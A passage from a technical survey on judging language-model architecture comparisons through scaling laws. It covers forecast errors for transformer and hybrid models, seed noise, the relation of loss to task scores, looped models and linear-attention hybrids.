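Merrill and colleagues checked their free fits, which used models of up to about 1 billion parameters, against three finished models.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Measured loss | Forecast loss | Forecast minus measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 7 billion | about 850 | 2.17 | 2.16 | −0.006 |
| Hybrid, 7 billion | about 790 | 2.136 | 2.142 | +0.006 |
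| Transformer, 32 billion | about 170 | 2.02 | 2.05 | +0.034 |

The two 7-billion-parameter models used roughly 240 times the compute of the largest fitted run, at a much higher ratio of tokens to parameters. Both loss forecasts were very good, within 0.28 percent of the measured values, but their errors had opposite signs and so added up when the models were compared. The fits correctly predicted which model would have the lower loss, but they predicted a gap of about 0.02 nats when the measured gap was about 0.03, an underestimate of more than a third.

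The forecast error for the 32-billion-parameter transformer was 1.69 percent, or 0.034 nats, which is about four-fifths of the 0.042-nat gap between the transformer and the hybrid that the same fits predict at 10^22 FLOPs. The transformer did better than its forecast, so the hybrid would have to beat its own forecast by a similar amount to keep its lead, but there is no 32-billion-parameter hybrid to test this.

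The 7-billion-parameter runs can also be compared without a fitted curve. The hybrid reached the same loss on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, with 35 percent fewer tokens than the transformer, which means the transformer needed about 1.5 times as many. This agrees well with the ratios projected for that size, 1.7 in the free fit and 1.5 in the fixed one, although those projections were for a different target loss. The hybrid was only partway through its learning-rate decay when it reached that loss, so 35 percent may be an underestimate.

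However, the two runs differed in more than architecture. Merrill and colleagues gave the hybrid 30 attention heads instead of 32, which brought it to 7.0 billion parameters (the transformer had 6.8 billion) and made it train slightly faster. They used a standard cosine learning-rate schedule for the hybrid instead of the transformer's improvised one, though the two schedules stayed close for most of training. They also trained the hybrid on an improved data mix developed for the 32-billion-parameter transformer.

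The data mix is the most serious of these differences. Both models trained on the newer mix did better than forecast, while the one trained on the older mix did slightly worse. Better data could produce that pattern, though three runs are too few to confirm that data quality is the cause. In preliminary runs on the older mix, the hybrid showed similar trends early in training, so the mix probably doesn't account for the whole advantage, but it could easily account for some of the 0.03 nats.

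Large runs can also reveal problems that a fitted curve doesn't show. The transformer's gradients spiked in size more and more often during training, while the hybrid's spikes stayed rare. Merrill and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that the hybrid is more stable.

### ArchSpace at up to ten times the fitted budget

Wang and colleagues fitted scaling curves to the two ArchSpace baselines using training budgets of up to 10^20 FLOPs. They then froze the fits and trained two larger runs of each baseline, near its best balance of parameters and tokens.

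| Baseline | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Measured loss | Forecast loss | Forecast minus measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 1.79 billion | 2.00 × 10^20 | 2.6290 | 2.6337 | +0.005 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.64 billion | 4.43 × 10^20 | 2.5418 | 2.5498 | +0.008 |
| OLMo3 | 1.91 billion | 2.98 × 10^20 | 2.6131 | 2.6053 | −0.008 |
| OLMo3 | 3.36 billion | 9.80 × 10^20 | 2.4888 | 2.4766 | −0.012 |

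Every forecast error is below 0.5 percent of the loss. But the forecasts are too high for Qwen3.5 and too low for OLMo3, so the errors add up when the two are compared. Both errors grow with compute, and the largest two total 0.020 nats. That is about ten times the gap of 0.002 that the frozen fits predict at 10^21 FLOPs. Anyone who relied on the fits would have wrongly concluded that Qwen3.5's lead was about to disappear.

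The measured runs suggest that Qwen3.5's lead shrank less than forecast. No two runs used the same compute budget, but the OLMo3 budgets lie on either side of the larger Qwen3.5 run's 4.43 × 10^20 FLOPs. Interpolating between the OLMo3 runs along a power law gives a loss of about 2.57 at that budget, 0.028 nats above Qwen3.5's. The same interpolation between the forecasts gives a gap of 0.010 nats. The gap measured at 10^20 FLOPs was 0.034 nats, so it had narrowed only slightly.

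The forecasts were less accurate for long training runs. Wang and colleagues trained both baselines at about 1 billion parameters on 130 to 160 tokens per parameter, while the longest ladder runs at that size had used 10 to 14. With the recipe they chose, the forecast was 1.52 percent too high for Qwen3.5 and 0.56 percent too high for OLMo3. The errors partly cancelled this time, but the predicted gap between the two models was still only about 0.026 nats, compared with a measured gap of 0.050. Some of the measured gap comes from tuning the recipe only for Qwen3.5.

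In the Qwen3.5 sweep, the forecast was off by only 0.07 percent at the law's recommended learning rate for that batch size, but by up to 1.73 percent at much higher rates, where the measured loss was lower. For the chosen recipe, about two-thirds of the error came from the loss surface and the rest from the law's mistaken penalty for a high learning rate. A developer who plans to train a small model for a long time should therefore test the forecast at a similar ratio of tokens to parameters, not only at a larger budget.

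The choice of formula also affects the size of the error. Wang and colleagues report in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* that the coupled surface predicted the largest model's losses with a typical error of 0.0056 nats, compared with 0.0174 for the additive surface.

### Noise between random seeds

Two runs of the same architecture with the same settings but different random seeds end at slightly different losses, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. A gap in loss between two single runs includes this noise.

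In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) measured how small a difference repeated runs can detect. They trained three versions of a 51-million-parameter transformer on 400 million tokens, with eight seeds each. One version could remove the part of each attention head's output that points in the same direction as the token's own value vector. This lowered the loss by an average of 0.0029 nats (p = 0.002). A control that removed an arbitrary direction raised the loss by 0.0011, which could be chance. All 24 runs cost about $16 in total.

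The comparison was paired, meaning that for each seed, all three versions started from the same weights and read the same data in the same order. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs, here about 0.002 nats, and let g be the gap to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of seeds is roughly

n = (2.9s/g)²

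so halving the gap quadruples the number of seeds. The table applies the formula to three levels of noise.

| Standard deviation of the difference (nats) | Seeds for a gap of 0.03 | Seeds for 0.01 | Seeds for 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.004 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 0.012 | 2 | 13 | 135 |

The middle row is based on *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), which trained each of four architectures with three seeds on 10 billion tokens. A gap of 0.0153 nats was clearly significant, and the test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 0.003 for a single run, or 0.004 for the difference between two independent runs. The last row is based on *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), where a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens had a standard deviation of 0.008. The smallest numbers in the table are optimistic because the formula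 treats the noise as known, but it cannot be estimated from one seed.

Pairing seeds reduces the noise only if a seed that gives one architecture a better result than usual tends to do the same for the other, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out. That is plausible for a small change to a transformer. A transformer and a recurrent model can share the data order, but they have different weights to initialize. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing only the starting weights produced a standard deviation of 0.0076, nearly as much as changing both the weights and the data order. Sharing only the data order may therefore help very little.

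Researchers also need to report the spread of the paired differences. *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers* (2026) used five paired seeds in its largest experiment but gave only a separate standard deviation for each design. Those figures don't show how strongly the paired results were correlated, so the paper did not claim that any design was significantly better.

Most large comparisons use one seed. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed training, used its compute for tuning instead of repeated runs and rounded its losses to two decimal places. Putting compute into tuning is often sensible, since a bad learning rate can raise the loss by 0.02 nats or more. If noise at 7 billion parameters is similar to the noise in the first two rows of the table, it can't explain a gap of 0.03 nats in Olmo Hybrid, but nobody has repeated those runs to measure it.

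### Lower loss and better task scores

Developers usually want a model that answers questions or writes code, and a lower loss does not guarantee that it will do these tasks better. Loss averages over every token in the test text, while a task score may depend on only a few tokens. Scores also have thresholds. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 10 to 20 percent, its loss on that token falls by 0.69 nats, but its multiple-choice score stays the same if a wrong answer still has a probability of 30 percent.

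Wang and colleagues found such disagreements in their sweep of learning rates and batch sizes, even though the architecture and data stayed the same. The run with the lowest loss, 2.4878, did not have the highest average score on their main set of tasks. On each of seven benchmark measures, a run with a higher loss did better. One run with a loss of 2.4958 scored 30.0 percent on social science questions, compared with 26.4 percent for the run with the lowest loss.

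Many of these scores are close to chance, which is about 25 percent for questions with four options, so part of the disagreement is probably noise. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the selected Qwen3.5 model scored 28 percent after pretraining and 80 percent after another 10 billion tokens of training, so the first score was a poor measure of what the model could learn. Across all eleven runs in the sweep, loss and average score had a correlation of −0.83. Loss was useful for identifying poor runs but not for ranking the best ones.

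Seeds also affect task scores. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark accuracy varied widely across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the data order was fixed. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage, was one of the few benchmarks with fairly stable scores.

Two architectures with similar average losses can still differ systematically in what they are good at. After pretraining, Olmo Hybrid scored 27.0 in mathematics, compared with 23.3 for the transformer, but it was behind in code (17.1 to 19.6) and in general question answering. Further training on selected data put the hybrid ahead in both code and question answering, so a developer who tested code only before that stage would have rejected the model that later did better.

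Extrapolating task scores directly is harder than extrapolating loss. Ivgi and colleagues fitted power laws to nine language tasks and used them to forecast the scores of a model with 85 million parameters. On SQuAD 1.1, a reading test where the small models followed a power law almost perfectly, the forecast score was 0.893 and the actual score was 0.880. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions, the fit was much looser, and the forecast score was 0.685 while the actual score was 0.776. The researchers recommend relying on such forecasts only when the power law fits the small models with an R² above 0.95.

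### When to train another rung

Another rung of the ladder means training both architectures at a higher budget. It is worth the compute if it costs less than the expected loss from choosing now. Suppose the forecast gap at the target budget is g, and its standard error is s, including the error in the gap from earlier held-out runs. If the errors are roughly normal, choosing the apparent winner now has an expected cost of

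sφ(g/s) − gΦ(−g/s)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The result is in nats, and the slope of the scaling curve converts it into compute.

The Olmo Hybrid forecasts, made without the 7-billion-parameter runs, show how the answer depends on the target. The middle column lists the extra compute needed to make up for the expected loss.

| Target budget (FLOPs) | Expected cost of choosing now | Cost of one run of each architecture at a tenth of the target |
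|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 8% of the target run | 20% |
| 10^23 | 31% of the target run | 20% |

For a single run at 10^22 FLOPs, the developer should choose the hybrid and skip the extra rung, because even a perfect answer would be expected to save less than half the compute the test uses. At 10^23 FLOPs, the forecast is uncertain enough that the test could save more compute than it uses. It could also do so at 10^22 FLOPs if the developer plans to use the winning design for three or more runs of that size. The developer should run the test only if the expected saving is well above the compute it uses, because tuning both architectures at the new budget takes additional compute and one more rung reduces the uncertainty without removing it.

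The rule also favors adding missing runs at budgets already tested before training at larger ones. ArchSpace already has an OLMo3 run at 9.8 × 10^20 FLOPs, so one Qwen3.5 run at the same budget would directly measure the gap between the two architectures, using half the compute of a new pair of runs.

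## Judging a study of ten architectures across model sizes

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, made the broadest early comparison of how architectures scale. They trained more than 100 models, from 15 million to a reported 40 billion parameters, to test whether an architecture that does well at one size also does well at others. They concluded that the best architecture changes with size and that the plain transformer improves fastest with scale. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second.

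### The design

All the models had an encoder and a decoder. Tay and colleagues trained each one for 2^19 steps (about 524,000) on the same English web text, with the same tokenizer, optimizer and type of learning-rate schedule. They then fine-tuned the models and tested them on 17 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, which test language understanding, and SQuAD, which tests reading.

The main results cover up to five sizes per architecture, called tiny, small, base, large and XL. The FLOPs below are for one forward pass, in the paper's units. The slope is how many nats the loss falls for each tenfold increase in FLOPs.

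| Architecture | What it changes | Loss, smallest to largest | FLOPs, smallest to largest | Published slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | – | 2.47 to 1.49 | 1.2 to 64 | 0.54 |
| Gated units | Multiplies feed-forward values by a learned gate | 2.35 to 1.49 | 1.3 to 61 | 0.49 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | Blends several output distributions | 2.37 to 1.45 | 1.3 to 112 | 0.43 |
| Evolved Transformer | Uses a layer design found by automated search | 2.45 to 1.55 | 1.3 to 71 | 0.44 |
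| Funnel Transformer | Shortens the sequence inside the encoder | 2.58 to 1.61 | 1.1 to 40 | 0.47 |
| Universal Transformer | Applies the same layers repeatedly | 2.73 to 1.67 | 1.8 to 28 | 0.50 |
| ALBERT | Shares one set of parameters among all layers | 2.36 to 2.20 | 3.6 to 32 | 0.08 |
| Switch Transformer | Uses a mixture of experts | 2.01 to 1.62 | 3.3 to 43 | 0.23 |
| Performer | Uses linear attention | 2.88 to 2.16 | 1.1 to 33 | 0.25 |
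| Lightweight convolution | Combines nearby tokens with fixed weights | 2.50 to 1.75 | 1.2 to 77 | 0.32 |
| Dynamic convolution | Lets those weights depend on the token | 2.46 to 1.82 | 1.4 to 78 | – |
| MLP-Mixer | Mixes tokens in the encoder without attention | 2.15 to 1.61 | 3.8 to 48 | 0.32 |

The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead of the plain transformer at the smallest size and behind at the largest. Performer fell further behind as it grew. From base to large, its loss improved by 2.7 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the plain transformer. (The rounded losses in the results table give 3.1 and 8.0 percent.)

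As ALBERT was scaled up, its pretraining loss improved, but its GLUE score fell from 73.7 to 62.9 and its SQuAD score from 77.1 to 27.3. Tay and colleagues' description of ALBERT as getting worse with scale therefore applies only to its downstream task scores. Their version also shared parameters between the encoder and the decoder, which they suggest may partly explain the decline.

### The same results at equal compute

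Models with the same size label often used different amounts of compute, so the next table compares each variant's loss with the plain transformer's loss interpolated to the same FLOPs. Differences are in nats, and a positive number means the variant had the lower loss.

| | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated units | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
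| Switch Transformer | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Evolved Transformer | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.08 | – |

The Evolved Transformer is a poor example of a small-scale advantage that reverses. Its early win disappears after adjusting for compute, because its tiny model used 8 percent more FLOPs. At that size, it also scored only 0.3 points higher on GLUE and 4 points lower on SQuAD.

Gated units did lose most of their lead, but this may not reflect how they scale. The tiny gated model had 26 million parameters and the plain one 16 million, while the XL models were almost equal in size. The largest plain transformer also trained for the same number of steps as the smallest, despite having about 180 times as many parameters. Fixing the number of steps this way can make a useful change seem to fade with scale, as in the earlier calculation for experts.

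The Switch Transformer led at every size except XL. In a footnote, Tay and colleagues call the XL model's scaling "pretty sub-optimal". The XL model had twice as many layers as the large model and four times as many experts per layer. The table lists it at 29.6 billion parameters, but the text gives 40 billion. Excluding this run raises the slope of a line through the Switch results from 0.36 to 0.50.

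The mixture of softmaxes had the lowest loss of any XL model, 1.45 compared with 1.49 for the plain transformer, but with 76 percent more FLOPs. That difference in FLOPs is doubtful, because the two models had the same number of parameters and trained at nearly the same speed, 1.2 and 1.3 steps per second. Going from large to XL also quadruples the size of the plain transformer's layers, yet its listed FLOPs less than double. The listed FLOPs for the plain XL transformer are probably too low, so the mixture of softmaxes' lead may be real.

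### Why the slopes are weak evidence

An undercount of FLOPs at the largest size makes the plain transformer's slope too steep. If its XL model used as many FLOPs as the mixture-of-softmaxes model, the slope would fall from 0.54 to 0.48, close to the mixture-of-softmaxes slope of 0.46.

The slopes also come from straight lines fitted to loss against the logarithm of compute, with no term for irreducible loss. But the plain transformer's loss falls by 0.93 nats per tenfold increase in FLOPs between the tiny and small models, and by only 0.29 between the base and large models. So an architecture tested mostly at small sizes, or one that starts with a very high loss, will tend to get a steeper slope.

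Each line through the main results is fitted to three to five points, and Tay and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Refitting those points reproduces the published slope of 0.54 for the plain transformer, but gives steeper slopes for the Funnel Transformer (0.60) and the Universal Transformer (0.83). The published slopes may include extra runs with other settings, but a ranking that depends on which runs are included can't establish that the plain transformer scales best.

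Tuning is another problem, because the training recipe closely followed that of T5, a plain transformer, and the paper describes no separate hyperparameter search for each architecture. A slightly wrong learning rate can't explain Performer's shortfall of more than 0.4 nats, but tuning could explain part of why the shortfall grows with model size. Either way, the result applies only to one early form of linear attention.

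For models that share parameters, the ranking can change depending on whether models are compared by parameters or by FLOPs. The large Universal Transformer had 283 million parameters and a loss of 1.67. That is 0.05 nats lower than the interpolated loss of a plain transformer with as many parameters, but 0.03 nats higher than that of one with equal FLOPs. Tay and colleagues first tried to scale the Universal Transformer by repeating its layers more often, which did not help, so they widened its feed-forward layers instead. Its curve therefore doesn't show what happens as the number of repetitions grows.

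The most secure finding is that architectures with the same pretraining loss differed greatly after fine-tuning, because this comparison doesn't depend on FLOPs or slopes. The XL lightweight convolution model matched the base transformer's loss of 1.75 but scored 73.3 on GLUE, while the transformer scored 83.8. The XL MLP-Mixer matched the large transformer's loss of 1.61 but scored 57.3, while the transformer scored 86.4. Tay and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks require the encoder to relate one passage to another, which convolutions do poorly. Using the same fine-tuning recipe for every architecture may have widened these gaps, but it probably doesn't explain a difference of 29 points.

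### Later tests of gated units and experts

Gated units did better in a newer test where token counts grew with model size. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) compared SwiGLU, a gated unit, with squared ReLU, an ungated one, in mixture-of-experts models that combine attention with Mamba-2 layers. As total parameters increased from 1 billion to 30 billion, SwiGLU's advantage in training loss grew from 0.42 percent (0.008 nats) to 0.99 percent (0.015 nats). Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that a 1 percent lower loss is equivalent to 20 to 25 percent faster training, less up to 5 percent because SwiGLU runs more slowly.

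The trend is not perfectly steady, since the advantage dipped at 4 billion parameters and the validation gap narrowed between 14 and 30 billion. The largest model was also trained on most of its data at least twice. Still, SwiGLU won at all six sizes, which counts against the idea that gating helps only small models.

Mixture-of-experts models also did well in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026). At 5 × 10^20 training FLOPs, models with 0.3 billion active parameters and an eightfold or larger pool of experts scored higher on average than a dense model with 1 billion parameters. Together with the earlier evidence on growing token counts, this suggests that the Switch Transformer's low slope came from the way Tay and colleagues scaled it.

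### Looped models with limited memory or limited compute

Most recent work on parameter sharing concerns looped transformers, which descend from the Universal Transformer and usually have separate layers before and after the repeated block. Looping adds computation without adding parameters, so how well a looped model compares with a standard one depends on whether the two have equal parameters or equal computation.

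If the number of parameters is fixed, extra compute can go into more loops or more training tokens. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses in models with 140 million and 370 million parameters. For the smaller model, the best number of loops rose from 2 at 10^18 FLOPs to 10 at 6.4 × 10^19. The unlooped model had the higher average score across benchmark tasks at three of the six compute budgets, including the two smallest, but the looped model led by 16.2 to 15.0 at the largest.

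However, at that budget the unlooped model would train on more than 500 tokens per parameter, by the 6ND estimate. A developer who could use a larger model would not train a small one for that long. The result therefore supports looping when memory limits model size.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, instead held the computation per token fixed. All their models ran 20 layers, but the looped ones had fewer distinct layers. They fitted 116 runs with the surface

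L = E + A/(N₁ + r^φ N₂)^α + B/D^β

where N₁ is the number of parameters used once, N₂ is the number in the looped block and r is the number of loops. If φ were 1, a block looped r times would be worth r separate blocks, and if it were 0, the extra loops would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so four loops are worth about 1.9 blocks but require the compute of four.

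At equal compute, models with two loops had a loss 0.03 to 0.06 nats higher than unlooped ones, and models with eight loops had a loss 0.09 to 0.12 nats higher. Schwethelm and colleagues then trained a four-loop model and an unlooped one with about 20 times the largest compute budget used in the fit. The looped model's loss was 0.061 nats higher, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 measured for four loops in the smaller runs. This is good evidence that the disadvantage doesn't quickly disappear with scale, at least for dense models trained with this recipe.

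The value of a loop can change with the design. Hyperconnections, which carry parallel streams of information between loops, raised φ to 0.65. But Schwethelm and colleagues did not add them to the unlooped baseline, which might also have improved with them.

The power r^φ implies that extra loops keep adding capacity. Chen and colleagues tested a formula in which the gain approaches a limit that rises with the number of experts. When both were fitted to runs of dense models with up to eight loops, the bounded formula predicted the loss at 16 loops with a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for the power.

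Under their fitted law for mixture-of-experts models, looping is also best mainly when memory is scarce. For a training budget of 5 × 10^21 FLOPs, the best choice is two loops if the weights must fit in 3 GB and no looping if they can take up 10 GB. In a much larger test at matched training compute, a looped model with 1.3 billion total parameters roughly equalled an unlooped one with 2.9 billion on two reasoning benchmarks. The looped model's average over all 14 benchmarks was lower (46.7 compared with 50.2), even with four loops and about 1.5 times the compute per generated token.

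### Where the gains of looped mixture-of-experts models come from

A mixture-of-experts model can loop without giving up parameters. The designer narrows the layers to offset the compute of the extra pass, then adds experts to restore the total parameter count. This approach has produced the strongest results for looping at equal compute, but their cause is disputed.

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) compared looped and unlooped models at equal training time instead of equal FLOPs. The looped models had higher average benchmark scores at four sizes. In a larger comparison, a 20-billion-parameter looped model overtook a 30-billion-parameter unlooped one after about 600 billion tokens. The looped model performed about 1.4 times as much nominal computation, but it used less memory, which allowed larger batches on each device, so each training step took about as long. The result is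 useful to a developer with similar hardware, but it doesn't show that looping saves FLOPs. The learning rate also stayed constant after warmup, and the ranking could change if the rate were decayed.

*SMELT* (2026) compares looped and unlooped models with the same FLOPs per token, total parameters and memory for storing earlier tokens. The looped models run the middle half of their layers twice. Separate loss surfaces for the two designs, covering models with up to 54 billion parameters, give compute-optimal exponents of 0.250 for looped models and 0.237 for unlooped ones. Looping saves 7 to 10 percent of training compute at 10^20 FLOPs and 15 to 18 percent at 10^21, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2 at the larger budget.

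A saving within the tested range is well supported, because the 95 percent intervals at both budgets exclude zero and come from resampling whole training runs instead of individual points. It is less certain that the saving grows with the budget, because the intervals overlap. With the least sparse models, for example, they are 1 to 22 percent at 10^20 FLOPs and 8 to 28 percent at 10^21.

In *LoopTitan*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the gain comes from sharing parameters or from the other changes in the recipe. They started with a 12-layer unlooped model and a looped model that runs six of its layers twice, for a total of 18 layer executions. They then built a control with 18 separate layers and the same width as the looped model. They gave each middle layer of the control half as many experts to keep its total parameters nearly the same as the looped model's.

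| Change in loss from the 12-layer model (thousandths of a bit per byte) | AdamW optimizer | Muon optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Looped model | −6.3 | −3.2 |
| Control without sharing | −7.0 | −3.8 |

The control did at least as well as the looped model with either optimizer, and the differences were within the noise. Most of the gain came from the deeper, narrower shape. Halving the output of the looped layers contributed some of the gain with AdamW but none with Muon. Tian and colleagues prove that this halving is equivalent to changing those layers' initial weights, learning rate and weight decay, so it is a form of tuning. *SMELT* uses AdamW and halves the output only in its looped models, so part of its saving may come from better-tuned layers.

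The two papers' results on depth are harder to reconcile. In *SMELT*, an unlooped model with 18 layers (loss 1.954) did worse than one with 12 (1.945), while the looped model reached 1.926. But Tian and colleagues found that 18 unlooped layers were better than 12. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the 12-layer model trained on about 25 tokens per active parameter in the main comparison, whereas *SMELT* trained models on up to about 1,000. Sharing parameters might still help in very long runs. Training the control without parameter sharing at *SMELT*'s sizes and token counts would test this directly.

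## Judging comparisons of efficient-attention and hybrid models with transformers

Performer, the linear-attention model in Tay and colleagues' study, fell further behind the plain transformer as it grew. Newer designs have done much better, and testing them is now the main use of scaling curves for comparing architectures. Developers want these designs because they limit the computation and memory that long texts require, and researchers fit scaling curves to find out what a model loses in return.

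Little of the saving from efficient attention comes during training. *Every Attention Matters* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear attention has a pronounced advantage only beyond about 8,000 tokens, whereas most pretraining uses passages of 4,000 to 8,000. A new design therefore only has to match the transformer on a plot of loss against training compute, because the benefit comes later, when people use the model on long texts. This reasoning holds only if the loss reflects how well a model handles long texts.

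### How linear attention fixes the size of the memory

In each attention head, every token produces three vectors of width d: a query q, a key k and a value v. For the token at position t, full attention computes

oₜ = Σ exp(qₜ·kₛ/√d) vₛ / Σ exp(qₜ·kₛ/√d)

where both sums run over all tokens s up to t. The output is an average of the earlier values, with most weight on the tokens whose keys match the query. Because the exponential ties each query to each key, the model has to store every key and value and go through all of them again for each new token. Engineers call this store the key-value cache.

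Linear attention drops the exponential and the division, which leaves

oₜ = Σ (qₜ·kₛ) vₛ = (Σ vₛkₛᵀ) qₜ = Sₜqₜ

The sum in brackets doesn't involve the query, so the model can build it up as it reads:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The state S is a d × d matrix, however long the text is. At a typical width of d = 128, it holds 16,384 numbers. A full-attention head with its own keys and values stores 256 numbers per token, so its cache outgrows the state after 64 tokens and is 2,048 times as large after 131,072 tokens.

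The drawback is interference between stored items. If a query matches the key kⱼ, the model retrieves

Skⱼ = (kⱼ·kⱼ) vⱼ + Σ (kₛ·kⱼ) vₛ

where the sum covers all the other tokens. The first term is the value it wants, and the rest is noise from every key that is not perpendicular to kⱼ. A 128-dimensional space has only 128 mutually perpendicular directions, so a head can hold about 128 associations cleanly, the same figure that *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives. A model with full attention can search the whole text once it has the query, while a model with a fixed state has to choose what to keep beforehand.

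Newer designs clear space in the state. Lightning attention multiplies the old state by a fixed factor below 1 at each step, so older text fades. Mamba-2 lets that factor depend on the token. Gated DeltaNet also erases whatever the state holds for the current key before it writes the new value:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here α sets how much of the old state the model keeps, and β sets how strongly it overwrites. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, looking up kₜ immediately afterwards returns exactly vₜ. Kimi Delta Attention, from *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), refines this rule by giving each feature dimension its own forgetting rate.

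Such details can matter as much as the choice between architectures. Han and colleagues lowered a hybrid's training loss by about 0.04 nats just by changing how the decay rate varies from head to head, which is about as large as the gap Merrill and colleagues forecast between their transformer and hybrid at 10^22 FLOPs. A scaling curve for one kind of linear attention is therefore weak evidence about another.

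### Pure linear models have low loss but poor recall

In *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, Shen, Li and colleagues compared a LLaMA-style transformer with three models that have no full attention (TNL, HGRN2 and cosFormer2). They trained each architecture at six sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens, and fitted power laws without an irreducible loss. The fitted losses below assume that the laws measure compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs), the unit consistent with the fitted model sizes. The test scores are for the 7-billion-parameter models.

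| | Exponent | Fitted loss at 10^22 FLOPs | Commonsense questions | Finding a hidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.0798 | 2.54 | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| TNL | 0.0768 | 2.46 | 58.6 | 20.5 |
| HGRN2 | 0.0753 | 2.43 | 58.8 | 30.8 |
| cosFormer2 | 0.0756 | 2.51 | 57.9 | 23.6 |

All three linear models had a lower loss than the transformer at equal compute and answered more commonsense questions correctly. But the transformer scored about twice as high as the best of them at retrieving an answer buried in a long text. This gap widened between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, as the transformer's score rose from 44 to 60 and the best linear score rose only from 28 to 31. The weakness seems specific to exact retrieval, since cosFormer2 slightly outscored the transformer on SCROLLS, a set of summarization, question-answering and inference tasks on long documents.

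The transformer has the largest exponent, which would mean that it eventually catches up on loss too, but Shen and colleagues counted attention as if every token attended to the whole passage, including later tokens. With their 8,192-token passages, this overstates the transformer's compute by 57 percent at the smallest width and 14 percent at the largest. A rough correction lowers the transformer's exponent to about 0.077, the same as TNL's, and removes about a third of TNL's lead at 10^22 FLOPs.

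Their estimates of the best balance between parameters and tokens are harder to trust. For TNL, the product of the fitted optimal model size and token count grows as C^1.12, where C is compute. A linear model's compute is almost exactly proportional to that product, so the exponent should be 1.

The lower loss is still plausible, because Beck and colleagues also found that xLSTM, another purely recurrent design, beat transformers at equal compute. But neither the low loss nor the poor recall carries over to hybrids, because even a few full-attention layers let a model search the whole text. Researchers therefore have to test hybrids and purely recurrent models separately.

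### How much full attention a hybrid needs

In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) first tried 21 small designs on small artificial tasks that take only minutes of training. The tasks test ordinary, fuzzy and noisy recall, selective copying, compression and memorization. The researchers gave every fixed-state design the same total state size and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each design on each task. Designs that alternated different kinds of layer scored 8.1 percent higher on average than designs with one kind.

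They then trained more than 500 language models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, in IsoFLOP sweeps. At every compute budget, the hybrids did best when a quarter of the layers that mix information between tokens used attention. When the researchers also took memory into account, the best share was 10 percent.

The best hybrids had up to 20 percent lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than the best existing designs at equal compute. A 20 percent reduction in perplexity is a 0.22 nat reduction in loss, several times the gap in Olmo Hybrid. Several of the new hybrids also used mixture-of-experts layers, which probably account for part of the difference.

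Scores on the artificial tasks correlated with the perplexity of the compute-optimal language models. The clearest evidence comes from five successive versions of Hyena, a convolutional design that Poli and some of the same colleagues had invented. Each version added a known improvement, such as attention layers or experts, so the tasks look useful for refining a design. It is less clear whether they can rank unrelated architectures, and Poli and colleagues found the correlation strongest within one family.

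Han and colleagues used scaling curves to choose the ratio of linear-attention to full-attention layers in models that they then released. Each group of layers had M linear-attention layers followed by one full-attention layer, and they fitted a curve of training loss against compute for each of several values of M. The hybrids had a lower loss than full attention throughout, and M = 7 did well at large compute budgets. They chose M = 4 for a model with 16 billion total parameters and M = 7 for one with 104 billion.

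The differences between neighboring ratios are probably small. Zhang and colleagues tested five ratios in a mixture-of-experts model with 653 million active parameters. The table converts their perplexities into nats above the 3:1 model.

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Extra training loss | Extra validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
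| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| 15 | 0.012 | 0.030 |

Models with 1 to 7 linear layers per full-attention layer have losses within 0.01 nats of one another, close enough that another random seed might reorder them. The model with 15 linear layers per full-attention layer had a lower training loss than the full-attention model, but a higher loss on validation text, which differed considerably from the training data. Loss alone therefore leaves a wide choice of ratios. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) narrows it by recommending three to six linear layers per full-attention layer to match a transformer's recall.

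### The small saving in Kimi Linear

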